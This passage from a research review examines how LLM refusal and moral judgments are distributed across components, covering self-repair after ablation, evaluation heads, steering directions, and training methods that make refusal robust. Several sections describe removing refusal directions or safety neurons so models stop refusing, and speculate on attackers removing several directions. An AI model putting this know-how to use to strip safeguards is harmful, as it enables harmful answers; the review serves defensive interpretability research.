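The same post compares 23 open models and finds that larger ones need a smaller share of their neurons for each token but a larger number. Within the Gemma 3 family, the number rises from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest. Safety neurons that make up 1% of a large model may therefore not be comparable to those that make up 1% of a small one, and the large model has more room for several neurons to do the same job.

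In a mixture-of-experts model, a backup neuron helps only on tokens that are routed to its expert. In the last layer of Sarvam-30B, English and the Indian languages share few harm-related experts. A neuron that could sustain a refusal in English might therefore stay inactive when someone makes the same request in Hindi.

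## Whether other components compensate after an ablation

An ablation shows how much the intact model relied on the removed component only if the other components keep working as before. But the outputs of later components often change, because those components read from the residual stream that the removed one wrote to. When these changes restore some of the lost behavior, researchers call it self-repair. Self-repair makes the removed component look less important than it was, and it can make the remaining components look like backups.

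Researchers detect self-repair by comparing a component's direct effect with its total effect. The direct effect is what the component's own output adds to the score of the model's answer. The total effect is how far that score falls when a researcher removes the component and lets the later layers respond. If a component adds 1 to the score but removing it lowers the score by only 0.3, changes elsewhere have made up the other 0.7.

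### Early evidence of self-repair

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, tested for compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they replaced the output of one layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts. In one example, after they ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed more to the answer, while the other attention layers hardly changed.

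The MLP blocks responded too. In the intact model, late MLP blocks lower the score of the most likely next word, and they lowered it less after an ablation. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. When McGrath and colleagues ablated layer 23 of 32, almost all of the response came from MLP blocks lowering the score less. Much of the apparent repair was therefore reduced suppression.

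The Chinchilla model showed self-repair even though its developers had not used dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network. Earlier researchers had suspected that dropout caused self-repair. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training itself may occasionally break components, which would favor networks that tolerate such losses.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated individual attention heads on ordinary text in several model families. They found self-repair, in which other components compensate for the ablated one, in many later layers, but its size varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the correct token's score rose after the ablation. They concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation.

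Rushing and Nanda identified normalization as one cause. Before computing its final scores, a model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and the remaining contributions grow. Suppose the right word has a score of 10, one head contributes 0.5 to it, and removing that head makes the divisor about 2% smaller. The remaining 9.5 becomes about 9.7, so the score falls by 0.3 instead of 0.5, even though no other component's output has changed. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they treat the figure as a rough indication.

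They also traced some self-repair to neurons that counteract an earlier head's output and do so less when that head is ablated. Different neurons did this on different text. In one small model, no neuron was among the ten that contributed most to self-repair on more than 16% of the tokens they examined.

Rushing and Nanda also describe a process that would be a real backup. An early component might write a signal that a task needs doing, and the first head able to do it would then clear the signal. If that head were missing, the signal would remain and a later head would respond to it. In GPT-2 small, the supposed backup heads supply names on some ordinary text even when nothing has been removed, which fits this idea. But other kinds of heads don't seem to have such backups.

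### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that these observations have a common explanation. They think the components that seem to compensate were already responding to the removed signal in the intact model. An ordinary ablation can't test this because it only compares the model with and without the component, so they changed the signal by degrees.

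Their models judged whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. Ahmad and colleagues recorded the activity of an important neuron on both statements, then set it to:

activity = m + λ(a − m)

Here a is the neuron's normal activity on the statement, and m is the midpoint between a and its normal activity on the partner. When the dose λ is +1, the signal is intact. At 0, the neuron's activity no longer differs between the two statements. At −1, the neuron has the activity it would normally have on the partner, so the signal is inverted.

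Standard ablations don't let researchers choose the dose. Suppose a neuron's activity is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, so the midpoint is 4. Setting the activity to zero gives a dose of −2 for the true statement, which reverses the signal and doubles its size, and a dose of +2 for the false one, which doubles the signal without reversing it. Replacing the activity with its average over a balanced set of statements gives a dose of about 0 overall, but Ahmad and colleagues found doses as large as 5.1, in one direction or the other, for individual pairs.

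They propose that a later unit's contribution to the correct answer follows a straight line:

contribution = own + γλ

The term "own" is what the unit contributes once the signal is gone, and γ is how strongly it responds to the signal. Ahmad and colleagues call a unit with negative γ a counterweight and one with positive γ a relay.

A counterweight with own = 2 and γ = −3 contributes −1 when the signal is intact, +2 when it is removed and +5 when it is inverted. The unit follows the same rule at every dose, so removing the signal doesn't switch it on. A researcher who saw only the first two values might conclude that the model had started using the unit as a replacement.

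### Tests on true/false verdicts

Ahmad and colleagues tested four models from 2024. In each, they identified one or two core neurons and measured how much inverting those neurons' signal reduced the model's preference for correct answers. The table also shows what each model's strongest counterweight contributed, calculated from the fitted values of own and γ.

| Model | Core neurons | Preference lost when inverted | Counterweight, signal intact | Signal removed | Signal inverted |
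|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 1 | 52.7% | −0.05 | −0.02 | +0.02 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2 | 53.9% | −0.85 | −0.20 | +0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2 | 54.9% | −2.95 | −1.79 | −0.63 |
| Mistral-7B | 2 | 56.6% | −0.79 | −0.39 | about 0 |

Ahmad and colleagues interpret these percentages as the core's share of the verdict. Because the percentages come from inverting the signal, removing it would probably have a smaller effect. Even after the inversion, the models preferred the correct answer on average, so other parts of the network were enough to sustain that preference.

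The strongest counterweights compensated little for the ablation. All four still pushed against the correct answer when the signal was removed, unlike the unit in the worked example. Gemma's counterweight did support the correct answer when the signal was inverted. Disabling its contribution under that inversion cut the remaining preference for the correct answer by 31% on true statements and 22% on false ones. In Llama, the corresponding loss on true statements was only 1.7%.

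The main test covered 81 later units, mostly single neurons, whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth or falsity. γ was reliably different from zero for 68 of them, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. The balance might differ among other units, since the researchers selected these for their effect on truth-related words.

To check the shape of the response, Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line to the measurements at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then used it to predict the contributions at +½ and −½. The lines explained 65 to 91% of the variation at the new doses, depending on the model. Interpolating between neighboring measurements predicted these contributions better, so the responses are gradual but not exactly linear. They also level off when the dose goes beyond −1.

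The gradual response is evidence against a unit that stays inactive until the signal disappears, but it isn't conclusive. The lines are averages over several hundred pairs of statements, and a unit that switched on at a different dose for each pair could also have an average that rises smoothly. The stronger evidence is that many of the units, including the four in the table, already counted against the correct answer before the intervention.

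The connection also seems to be built into the models' weights. Ahmad and colleagues measured how closely the vector a core neuron writes matches the weights through which a later unit reads the stream. Units with closer matches tended to have larger values of γ, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82, but the match didn't show whether a unit was a counterweight or a relay. Leading counterweights responded the same way in versions of the models without instruction training, so the pattern probably arises in pretraining. Normalization explained at most 4.5% of the change in the three units checked for it. This doesn't contradict Rushing and Nanda's larger estimate, because inverting a signal doesn't necessarily reduce the stream's norm the way deleting a component does.

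Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, provide independent evidence that parts of intact models oppose each other. In five of seven model families, each layer's output tends to partly reverse the previous layer's output. The average cosine between neighboring layers' outputs is about −0.2, whereas unrelated outputs would give a value near 0. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's output, the next layer's correction changed with it. The pattern develops during pretraining. But it is absent from GPT-2, so it can't explain the self-repair researchers have found there.

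### Counterweights and spare copies

The two explanations of self-repair compete most directly in GPT-2 small. *Conditional Co-Ablation* treats some of the model's attention heads as dormant backups. Removing the three main heads that supply a name reduced the model's preference for the right name only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing both groups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. Removing the main heads while holding the backups at their normal outputs lowered the preference by a further 0.57.

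Ahmad and colleagues varied the signal from two of the main heads and measured ten heads in later layers. Seven followed their law, and all seven were counterweights, including five that earlier work had labeled backups. The strongest counterweight by far was a head already known to suppress words the model is about to predict.

These findings are compatible, because a standing counterweight can produce the same ablation results as a dormant spare copy. Suppose one model's core adds 6λ to a score, and the counterweight from the worked example adds 2 − 3λ. In a second model, the core adds 5λ, and a spare copy adds 2 only after most of the core's signal is gone.

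| Intervention | Score with counterweight | Score with spare copy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 − 1 = 5 | 5 + 0 = 5 |
| Remove the core's signal | 0 + 2 = 2 | 0 + 2 = 2 |
| Remove the signal and the unit | 0 | 0 |
| Remove the signal, hold the unit at its intact value | 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Remove only the unit | 6 | 5 |
| Halve the core's signal | 3 + 0.5 = 3.5 | 2.5 + 0 = 2.5 |

In both models, removing the signal lowers the score by 3 points and removing both the signal and the unit lowers it by 5, more than the sum of the losses from removing each alone. Holding the unit at its intact value also lowers the score in both models. These tests can show that a unit takes part in self-repair, but not whether it was already responding to the core. Testing that requires removing the unit from the intact model or weakening the core gradually.

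A counterweight makes an ablation's effect look smaller than it should, but it doesn't necessarily preserve the decision. If own were 0 in this example, the counterweight would contribute −3 in the intact model and 0 after the removal. The score would fall by 3, from 3 to 0. That is only half of the 6 points the core had been adding, but it would leave no support for the answer.

A counterweight with a large enough positive value of own, however, has the same effect as a backup. GPT-2's backup heads may work this way. Their rise from 0.57 to 1.68 would fit a line with own = 1.68 and γ = −1.11 if removing the main heads amounted to a dose of 0. In that case, the backup heads would have been supporting the right name even before the ablation, with the main heads reducing that support. Whether a decision survives an ablation depends on what the remaining parts contribute afterwards, and a unit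 that was never dormant can make that contribution.

### What this could mean for refusal

Ahmad and colleagues studied factual verdicts at a single token, so extending their law to refusals or moral judgments is an inference. They suggest that counterweights might explain partial recovery after researchers remove a refusal direction, but they didn't test this. They say a component would count against their account if it had almost no connection to the signal in the intact model and became active only after the ablation. The initially inactive refusal features that Prakash and colleagues reported could be an example, but the first-token activity in Llama makes that uncertain.

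The most direct evidence on refusal shows that some components relay signals to others. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) studied attention heads that detect harm and others that promote refusal. Removing the detection heads weakened the refusal heads, whereas compensation would have strengthened them. The researchers also swapped the detection heads' outputs between matched harmful and neutral prompts, keeping everything earlier in the computation fixed. In five of six models, inserting the neutral output into the harmful run removed 19.5 to 34.6% of the difference in the refusal heads' contribution between the two prompts. Inserting the harmful output into the neutral run produced 39.4 to 70.6% of that difference. In the sixth model, Llama 3, the figures were 0.7% and 18.2%.

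If the detection heads' influence simply added to that of other components, the two percentages would be equal. The smaller loss on harmful prompts suggests that other components keep the refusal heads partly active, or that the refusal heads' response levels off when the harm signal is strong. The first would be a form of redundancy in detecting harm.

The last-layer attention in Sarvam-30B works against refusal. It could compensate for an ablation that weakens the refusal signal if its opposition weakened too, but Kompella and Mahajan's experiment doesn't show whether this happens.

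Arditi and colleagues erased the refusal direction at every layer, which also erased anything that later components wrote back along it. The resulting loss of refusal therefore doesn't show that these models lack self-repair. To test for self-repair, researchers would have to change the signal at one layer and leave the later layers unmodified.

Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by applying the dose scale to refusal. They would take closely matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests and measure how far the residual stream extends along the refusal direction for each request. At one layer, they would move the harmful request's value in small steps from its normal level (+1) to the harmless request's level (−1). At each step, they would measure what each later component adds to the refusal score, holding the normalization fixed so that rescaling isn't mistaken for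 repair.

If the researchers removed the refusal signal in steps, a counterweight's contribution to refusal would start to rise at the first step. If the counterweight opposed refusal in the intact model, removing it alone would make refusal more likely, perhaps even for borderline harmless requests. A spare copy would contribute nothing until most of the signal was gone, and removing it from the intact model would change nothing. The researchers would need to examine individual requests as well as averages, because abrupt changes that occur at different steps for different requests can look like a gradual rise when averaged.

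Tests of compensation would also need refusals that begin with different words. In McGrath and colleagues' study, late MLP blocks make whichever word is most likely less likely, so similar blocks might do this to the "I" in "I can't help with that" without being specific to refusal.

The same experiment would be easier to run on moral verdicts, which are closer to the true/false task. A model can give its verdict in one word, and researchers can write pairs of acts that differ in a single morally relevant detail.

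## Locating and steering ethical judgments

Liga and colleagues used pairs of acts described in nearly the same words to test whether a language model has components reserved for moral judgment, or whether it judges a theft with the same components it uses to judge a rude remark or a risky shortcut. If moral judgment has its own components, the general ones for judging conduct might serve as a backup, whereas damage to shared components would weaken all these judgments together.

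The study covered seven open base models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, and the instruction-tuned version of each. All of the models completed plain sentences, so the results may not apply to how they answer in a chat.

### How patching finds the heads

One pair of prompts is "Comforting a crying child at the playground is morally" and "Mocking a crying child at the playground is morally". Liga and colleagues scored each prompt by adding up the model's probabilities for 14 approving next words, such as "acceptable", and subtracting those for 14 disapproving ones, such as "wrong". The model's preference is the score for comforting minus the score for mocking.

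To find the attention heads behind this preference, they ran the mocking prompt again but copied in one head's output from the comforting prompt. Suppose comforting scores 0.6 and mocking −0.4, which makes the preference 1.0. If the copied output raises the score for mocking to −0.3, that head has an effect of 0.1. They repeated this for every head and turned the effects into shares:

share of a head = size of its effect ÷ sum of the sizes of all heads' effects

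Shares allow a fair comparison between pairs where every effect is large and pairs where every effect is small. They aren't fractions of the verdict, because the effects of single heads don't necessarily add up to the effect of all the heads together.

Liga and colleagues selected ten heads in each model, using 73 moral pairs and 32 neutral pairs about topics such as the weather in Paris. They then tested those heads on new pairs, since heads tend to look more specialized on the pairs used to choose them.

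### Why the test needs other norms

The prompt about the crying child concerns morality, requires a judgment of someone's conduct and contains the word "morally". A head that changes the answer could be responding to any of these three features.

Comparing moral pairs with neutral ones doesn't separate these explanations, and it makes almost the whole model seem involved in moral judgment. In Llama-3.2-1B, 442 of the 512 heads had significantly larger effects on the moral pairs than on the neutral ones. The average effect was 2.25 times as large on the moral pairs. This ratio fell to 1.03 when Liga and colleagues instead compared moral pairs with pairs about non-moral norms, using the same "is morally" sentence for both.

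The main test therefore used three kinds of pair, 227 in all. In 80 moral pairs, the two versions differ in something like harm, fairness or honesty. Another 107 pairs involve a different norm:

- prudence, such as inspecting or forgetting the tent before a camping trip
- etiquette, such as greeting or avoiding the host at a party
- aesthetics, such as trimming or hacking the hedges of a historic mansion
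- standards of evidence, such as verifying or trusting a surprising statistic before citing it

The remaining 40 pairs are descriptive and contain no judgment of anyone's conduct. Five annotators rated 242 candidate pairs without knowing their categories, and these ratings were used to select the final 227. On a scale from 0 to 3, the average moral rating was 2.8 for the moral pairs and 0.2 for the pairs about other norms.

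The models saw every pair both with and without the word "morally". Each explanation of the heads predicts a different result:

| What the heads respond to | Share on moral pairs ÷ share on other norms | Role without the word "morally" |
|---|---|---|
| Moral content | Well above 1 | Remains |
| Judgment by any norm | About 1 | Remains |
| The word "morally" | About 1 | Mostly disappears |
| Observed | 1.00 with the word, 0.90 without it | Remains |

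### The same heads for every norm

The observed ratios are consistent with the ten heads handling judgment by any norm. With the word "morally", the ratio was 1.00, with a 97.5% confidence interval of 0.92 to 1.07. Without it, the ratio was 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96), so the ten heads had a slightly smaller share on moral pairs. They still had four to five times the share of ten random heads, so they don't only detect the word.

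These heads came from a search that compared moral pairs with neutral ones, so it could have missed a more specialized group. To check, Liga and colleagues chose ten heads using half of the new moral pairs and tested them on the other half. The chosen heads favored moral pairs by a ratio of only 1.04 with the word "morally" and 0.99 without it. They then ran the same search on the pairs about other norms (prudence, manners, taste and evidence). Those heads favored their own category by 1.01 and 1.12, so the search for moral heads found no more specialization than this one.

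The heads aren't limited to norms either. Their share was about a fifth larger for non-moral norms than for descriptive pairs about things, such as a harvest after steady rain or severe drought. But Liga and colleagues also wrote descriptive pairs in which something good or bad happens to a person, such as winning or losing a raffle. Without the word "morally", the heads' share was the same for these pairs as for non-moral norms. The heads seem to help the model evaluate many kinds of things, especially what people do and what happens to them, so I will call them evaluation heads.

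### What survives without ten heads

Liga and colleagues then replaced each evaluation head's output with its average, so the heads no longer responded to differences between prompts. The table shows the median loss across the 14 models.

| Test | Preference lost |
|---|---|
| Moral pairs, with "morally" | 23% |
| Moral pairs, without it | 18% |
| Other norms, with "morally" | 28% |
| Other norms, without it | 21% |
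| ETHICS scenarios | 37 to 39%, depending on the prompt |
| Moral pairs, as a choice between options A and B | 24% |

ETHICS is a public benchmark of short everyday scenarios. Liga and colleagues took 200 acceptable scenarios from it, such as training an enormous dog to shake hands, and 200 unacceptable ones, then measured the gap between the models' scores for the two groups. Removing ten random heads reduced that gap by only 1 to 3%. On the study's own pairs, random heads from the same layers accounted for 2 to 3% of the preference.

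The effect was less consistent in individual models. On moral pairs with the word "morally", removing the evaluation heads did more damage than removing any of 20 random sets of heads in ten of the 14 models. When the models chose between two labeled options, this was true in only six, and removing the evaluation heads strengthened the preference in two instruction-tuned models.

Removing these ten heads leaves about four-fifths of the model's preference on moral pairs intact. In the crying-child example, a 23% loss reduces the preference from 1.0 to 0.77, so the model still favors comforting the child. The ten heads are therefore redundant for choosing between the two acts. A verdict on a single act is less robust, because a small loss could change the sign of a score close to zero.

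This doesn't show that the model has spare copies of the evaluation heads, because other components may have been contributing all along, or self-repair may have hidden part of the damage. The ten heads also weren't the most influential. Liga and colleagues chose them for the difference between their effects on moral and neutral pairs, and they report that removing the ten heads with the largest shares does more damage.

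The losses for other norms are at least as large as those for moral pairs, so the mechanisms for judging manners or prudence can't be an independent backup for moral judgment. A fault in these heads would weaken all of these judgments.

### A shared direction and a small moral remainder

The evaluation heads directly contribute a median of only 2.2% of the difference in answer scores, so they must act mainly through later components. Liga and colleagues found a signal in the later layers that could combine these contributions. They averaged the difference between the acceptable and unacceptable versions of the pairs about non-moral norms to get a direction, then added it to the residual stream at the last token, three-quarters of the way through the network.

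This raised the scores of both versions of a pair by 40 to 240% of the size of the preference. The scores rose for moral, non-moral and descriptive pairs in all 14 models. In the crying-child example, a rise of more than 0.4 would change the model's judgment of the mocking to approval. Directions computed only from moral pairs were also similar to those computed only from other norms, with cosines of 0.72 to 0.94.

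Many heads feeding one evaluation signal would resemble Case C, but only if removing the signal also abolished the preference.

Although the models use shared components, they still represent which standard each phrase involves. When prompted to complete "is a matter of" after each phrase, they gave the highest probability to the annotators' standard in 81 to 92% of cases, compared with 20% by chance. A classifier identified the standard 83% of the time from the output of the evaluation heads and did equally well with the output of ten random heads, so this information is widespread.

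To test whether the verdict depends on this information, Liga and colleagues looked for a direction associated with moral words in the eight models with up to 3 billion parameters. They used a Jacobian lens, which estimates at each layer which words the model is about to produce. Removing that direction, or replacing it with the direction for another standard, reduced the moral preference by 2 to 11% in seven of the eight models. Preferences on other pairs fell less or not at all.

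A loss of a few per cent could mean that the moral category has little influence on the verdict. It could also mean that other copies of the information compensated for the intervention, which changed only one layer at the last token. The result is best read as a lower limit on the category's influence.

Some neurons that mainly affect moral judgments seem to respond to the situation more than to the moral standard. Liga and colleagues removed 25 selected neurons per layer in four Llama models, which reduced the moral preference by 5 to 9% and hardly affected other judgments. They then compared scenarios that differ only in who bears the risk, such as driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt or your own. Removing the neurons weakened both judgments about equally.

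The SAE features that separated moral from neutral prompts mostly detected the word "morally". They were 70 to 99% as active on neutral phrases ending in that word, such as "The harvest after a season of steady rain is morally", as on moral phrases. Counting such features would greatly overstate how many signals support a moral verdict.

### Directions for different moral concerns

A model can use shared mechanisms for moral judgments without representing all moral content along one direction. Several studies use moral foundations theory, which divides moral concerns into categories such as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained a separate classifier on the activations of base models for each of these five categories and for a sixth, liberty.

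The six directions had an average cosine of about 0.26, compared with 0.013 for a matched set of non-moral concepts. They overlapped but still spanned five dimensions, the most that six directions can span once their average is subtracted. The overlap might reflect emotional tone instead of morality, which Reblitz-Richardson leaves open, or it might come from a general evaluation signal like the one Liga and colleagues found. Either way, these directions might play little part in the model's verdicts.

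In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) studied 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, using violations of social conventions as a control for moral violations. Directions for all five moral foundations were already distinguishable from the control in the base models. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, adding or subtracting a direction changed the model's answers to a moral questionnaire roughly in proportion to the strength of the intervention.

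Yu and colleagues also steered with the ten SAE features most similar to each direction. The effect matched or exceeded that of the original direction in 17 of 20 cases. They chose the features for their similarity to the direction and combined them into a single vector, so this result isn't evidence of ten separate mechanisms.

### Steering with context and moral history

Other studies vary the circumstances that influence a verdict. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) changes details of moral dilemmas, for example by turning anonymous hostages into the user's family. It also makes the benefits of breaking a rule explicit, or describes the victims' suffering more vividly. Across 22 models, these changes typically made the rule-breaking choice 5 to 15 percentage points more likely.

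In Llama-3.1-8B, the difference between the original and altered dilemmas provided a direction for steering. On 32 held-out scenarios, adding this direction amplified the effect of the context, and subtracting it cancelled or reversed the effect. The reversal shows that subtraction can push the model past neutral, so it is a stronger intervention than removing the direction. The steered model lost 1 to 3 points on general benchmarks.

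*Echoes of Deeds* (La Cava and Tagarelli, 2026) studies whether a person's past conduct affects a later decision. In one example, the model plays Alex, who must decide how much of an accidental €30 credit to return. The prompt first describes something unrelated that Alex did, which is good, bad or neutral. In eight models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, the researchers averaged the difference in activations between good and neutral histories, then used it to steer the models on prompts with neutral histories.

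At a common strength, adding the direction raised the probability of the most moral choice by up to 17.1 percentage points, and subtracting it lowered the probability by up to 16.4 points. As a control, La Cava and Tagarelli used a direction for favorable events with no moral content. The moral direction had a larger effect in 14 of 16 comparisons, so it does more than make the model generally positive.

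Steering can exaggerate how much a model normally relies on a representation. In seven of the eight models, adding the direction had a larger effect than describing a good deed. In OLMo 2 7B, a good history raised the probability of the moral choice by only 0.9 points, a change indistinguishable from zero, although adding the direction could shift the odds of that choice. The layer where the history was easiest to detect was usually not the one where steering worked best.

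### A removal that changed little

*Rule vs. Consequence* (Shi, 2026) is the only other study here that removed directions as well as adding them. Shi asked three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters whether an act was acceptable, in light of either a social rule or the act's consequences. One direction tracked which framing the question used, and another tracked whether the act was permissible. The two directions were almost uncorrelated.

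Adding or subtracting the framing direction in Qwen2.5-7B changed the log-odds of approval by an average of 1.72, compared with 0.78 and 0.64 for two random directions. But removing the framing and permissibility directions at one layer had almost no selective effect on the model's judgments. Shi interprets this as a sign that several circuits encode the information redundantly.

That is possible, particularly since Shi could recover both directions from nearly every layer of the other two models. Alternatively, the model may not use these directions in ordinary judgments. Steering would then work by activating a pathway that is normally inactive, as in Makelov and colleagues' toy network. Removing the directions from several layers at once could help distinguish the two explanations.

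It's also unclear how much the framing direction has to do with moral reasoning. On 32 newly worded questions, a classifier using the activations identified the framing 59% of the time, compared with 75% for a simple list of keywords. The direction may partly encode the wording of the original questions.

The interventions differ enough that their results can't all count as evidence of redundancy:

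| Study | What the researchers added or subtracted | What they removed | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liga and colleagues | A shared evaluation direction | Heads, neurons, features and a moral-category direction | Other norms and random heads |
| Yu and colleagues | Directions for five moral foundations | None | Violations of social conventions |
| Sauter and Schirmer | Directions for three kinds of context | None | Written instructions to the model |
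| La Cava and Tagarelli | A direction for moral history | None | A favorable but non-moral direction |
| Shi | Directions for framing and permissibility | Both directions, at one layer | Random directions |

### Do refusals and moral verdicts share components?

Refusals can sound like moral judgments, but that doesn't show that the two depend on the same internal signals. Joad and colleagues found that some refusal directions produced replies that stressed moral judgments or professional disclaimers, while others produced replies that stressed safety, illegality or harm.

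Reblitz-Richardson removed each model's refusal direction, then measured both the model's refusals and its accuracy on 48 moral judgments.

| Model | Refusals before | Refusals after | Judgment accuracy before | Judgment accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 7B | 57.5% | 0% | 75% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% | 0% | 87.5% | 81.2% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 90% | 47.5% | 75% | 60.4% |

As in the OLMo-3 test described earlier, OLMo-3 and Qwen2.5 both stopped refusing but judged acts about as accurately as before, with two more correct answers in OLMo-3 and three fewer in Qwen2.5. Their moral judgments evidently don't depend on the refusal direction. Their intact moral judgment also didn't act as a backup for refusal.

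Llama-3.1 lost seven correct answers when the extracted direction was removed, whereas removing random directions left its accuracy at about 75%. Reblitz-Richardson takes this as evidence that refusal and moral judgment are entangled in this model. But with the intervention at half strength, the model had already lost four correct answers while its refusal rate stayed at 90%. The extracted direction may therefore mix a signal for judgment with one for refusal, even if neither behavior depends on the other.

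Reblitz-Richardson used a patching experiment to compare what the two decisions depend on. The requests were matched, such as one for help embezzling an employer's funds and one for help managing them honestly. The experiment copied only part of the activity from one request to the other, the part that lay along directions separating moral from neutral text. The table shows how much of the effect of copying all the activity this reproduced in OLMo-3.

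| Moral directions copied | Effect on the refusal signal | Effect on the moral-judgment signal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 5% |
| 3 | 27% | 46% |
| 8 | 22% | 59% |
| 16 | 24% | 66% |

Copying more moral directions kept increasing the effect on moral judgment, but the effect on refusal stopped growing after three. Copying a single harm direction reproduced 33% of the effect on refusal, which is causal evidence that refusal in OLMo-3 depends on harm. Refusal also seems to depend on much that lies outside the moral directions.

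The contrast is less certain than it appears in the table. With only 42 pairs of requests, the confidence interval for a related comparison between refusal and judgment included zero. At an earlier layer, the figures were much closer, at 43% for refusal and 53% for judgment. In Llama-3.1, the figures at the same layer were 85% and 79%, so both decisions depended heavily on moral content. A fault in that content could affect both refusals and judgments there, even if separate components produce them.

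In another experiment on OLMo-3, Reblitz-Richardson removed the direction for moral judgment at one layer. Refusals rose from 62 to 74 out of 100 harmful requests, whereas removing random directions changed no decisions. The rise could mean that moral judgment influences refusal, but it is hard to infer a direction's normal role from this kind of removal, because removing the refusal direction in the same way changed 50 decisions, 33 of them towards refusing.

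These experiments compare directions and the information they carry, so they don't show whether the same heads or neurons produce refusals and moral verdicts. In OLMo-3, the ten heads that contribute most to the refusal signal account for 45% of the heads' combined contribution, and it takes 67 heads to reach 80%. What these ten heads detect in the text overlaps only weakly with the moral directions. But Reblitz-Richardson didn't identify the heads that produce moral verdicts, and Liga and colleagues didn't measure refusals.

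Moral verdicts survive the loss of ten heads, while refusals often fail when researchers remove one direction. These results don't show that moral verdicts are more redundant than refusals, because refusal in Llama-2 7B also survived the removal of a set of heads in Arditi's earlier work. A fair comparison would remove the evaluation heads and the shared evaluation direction from a chat model, one at a time, and measure both refusals and moral verdicts after each removal.

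## Training models to spread refusal across more components

Removing one direction from a model's activations often stops it from refusing, and this may be partly due to the wording of its training data. Many of the example refusals begin with the same word, such as the "I" in "I'm sorry". In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets argues that this repetition pushes the model's activations the same way for every harmful request. If so, developers could make refusal less fragile by varying the examples. Other researchers have tried disabling parts of the model during training, so that it has to learn to refuse without them.

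### Why refusals that begin alike share a direction

To score the possible next words, a model compares its final activation with a vector for each word. Suppose a training example pairs a harmful request with a refusal that begins with "I". To make "I" more likely, the activation should move in this direction:

vector for "I" − average of all word vectors, weighted by the model's current predictions

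The second term varies with the request, but the first is the same for every refusal that begins with "I". If all the refusals begin that way, training pushes all the activations partly in the same direction.

Labunets measures this concentration with the stable rank, which estimates how many directions a set of vectors effectively spreads over. It is the vectors' total squared length divided by the part of that total that lies along the dominant direction. To apply it to the target words, give each word its own axis and represent each refusal as a vector of length 1 along the axis of its first word. The total is then the number of refusals, and the part along the dominant direction is the number that begin with the commonest word:

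stable rank = 1 ÷ share of refusals that begin with the commonest word

If 60 of 80 refusals begin with "I", the stable rank is 80/60, or 1.33. If the 80 are split evenly among eight openings, it is 8. Adding a few unusual refusals to a dataset hardly raises the stable rank. In the first example, it would still be 1.33 even if the other 20 refusals all began differently.

This formula describes the target words, so Labunets also measured what training does to the activations of OLMo-2 1B, a chat model with one billion parameters. Labunets took one small training step on the first word of the reply to each of 60 prompts and recorded how the activation changed. The average change in a middle layer pointed towards refusal when the reply was a refusal, and the other way when it was a harmful answer or random English words. Random words have nothing to do with harm, so the refusal direction may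 partly separate the usual opening from other openings.

The changes were also about as concentrated as the refusal activations, with stable ranks of roughly 1 to 3. In the middle layer, the main axis of the changes only partly matched the refusal direction, with an average cosine of 0.56.

### Varying the openings

Labunets then tested whether varying how refusals open makes refusal harder to remove. Labunets paired 40 harmless chemistry prompts that the model normally answers with refusals, and trained five versions of the model on them. The versions used 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different openings, each about equally often. Since the versions might learn at different speeds, Labunets compared each one at the first checkpoint where it refused at least 60% of the prompts.

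With more openings, the activations spread over more directions, and removing the mean-difference direction eliminated fewer refusals. The largest drop in the refusal rate from this removal at any point in training was 55 percentage points with eight openings and 37.5 points with 16.

Stable rank measures variety across requests, so a higher value doesn't establish redundancy. Suppose eight groups of requests each push the stream 4 units along a different direction, with all eight directions at right angles. The stable rank is 8. The mean-difference direction lies midway between all eight, so removing it takes only half a unit from each request's own signal and leaves 3.5. If later layers read the eight signals separately, the model still refuses. But each request has only one signal, and removing it would stop the model from refusing that request. The chemistry experiment could have produced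 this pattern if the model learned to refuse different prompts in different words.

Labunets did not test removing several directions at once, which would help settle the question. An attacker who removed eight directions might do as well against a model trained on eight openings as an attacker who removes one direction does against a model trained on one. The study also covers only one small model and only supervised fine-tuning, while developers usually train on preferences as well. Labunets computed each direction from the same prompts used to test it, so removal may be less effective on new prompts than the results suggest.

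### Training with key neurons disabled

Xie and colleagues try to create backups for refusal directly with Distributed Safety Alignment. They estimate how much each MLP neuron contributes to refusals, then keep the top 8,000 disabled throughout training. They also switch off a random 15% of the remaining neuron activity at every step, so that refusal doesn't come to depend on another small group. The model learns to refuse 2,000 harmful prompts while still answering harmless ones. They turn all the neurons back on after training.

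The table shows how many of 313 harmful questions each model answered after the researchers removed its safety neurons. They searched for these neurons again in each trained model, so they weren't just removing neurons the model had stopped using.

| Model | Original | Standard safety training added | Distributed Safety Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 248 | 175 | 30 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 252 | 203 | 10 |
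| Qwen2.5-7B | 279 | 245 | 9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 270 | 255 | 18 |
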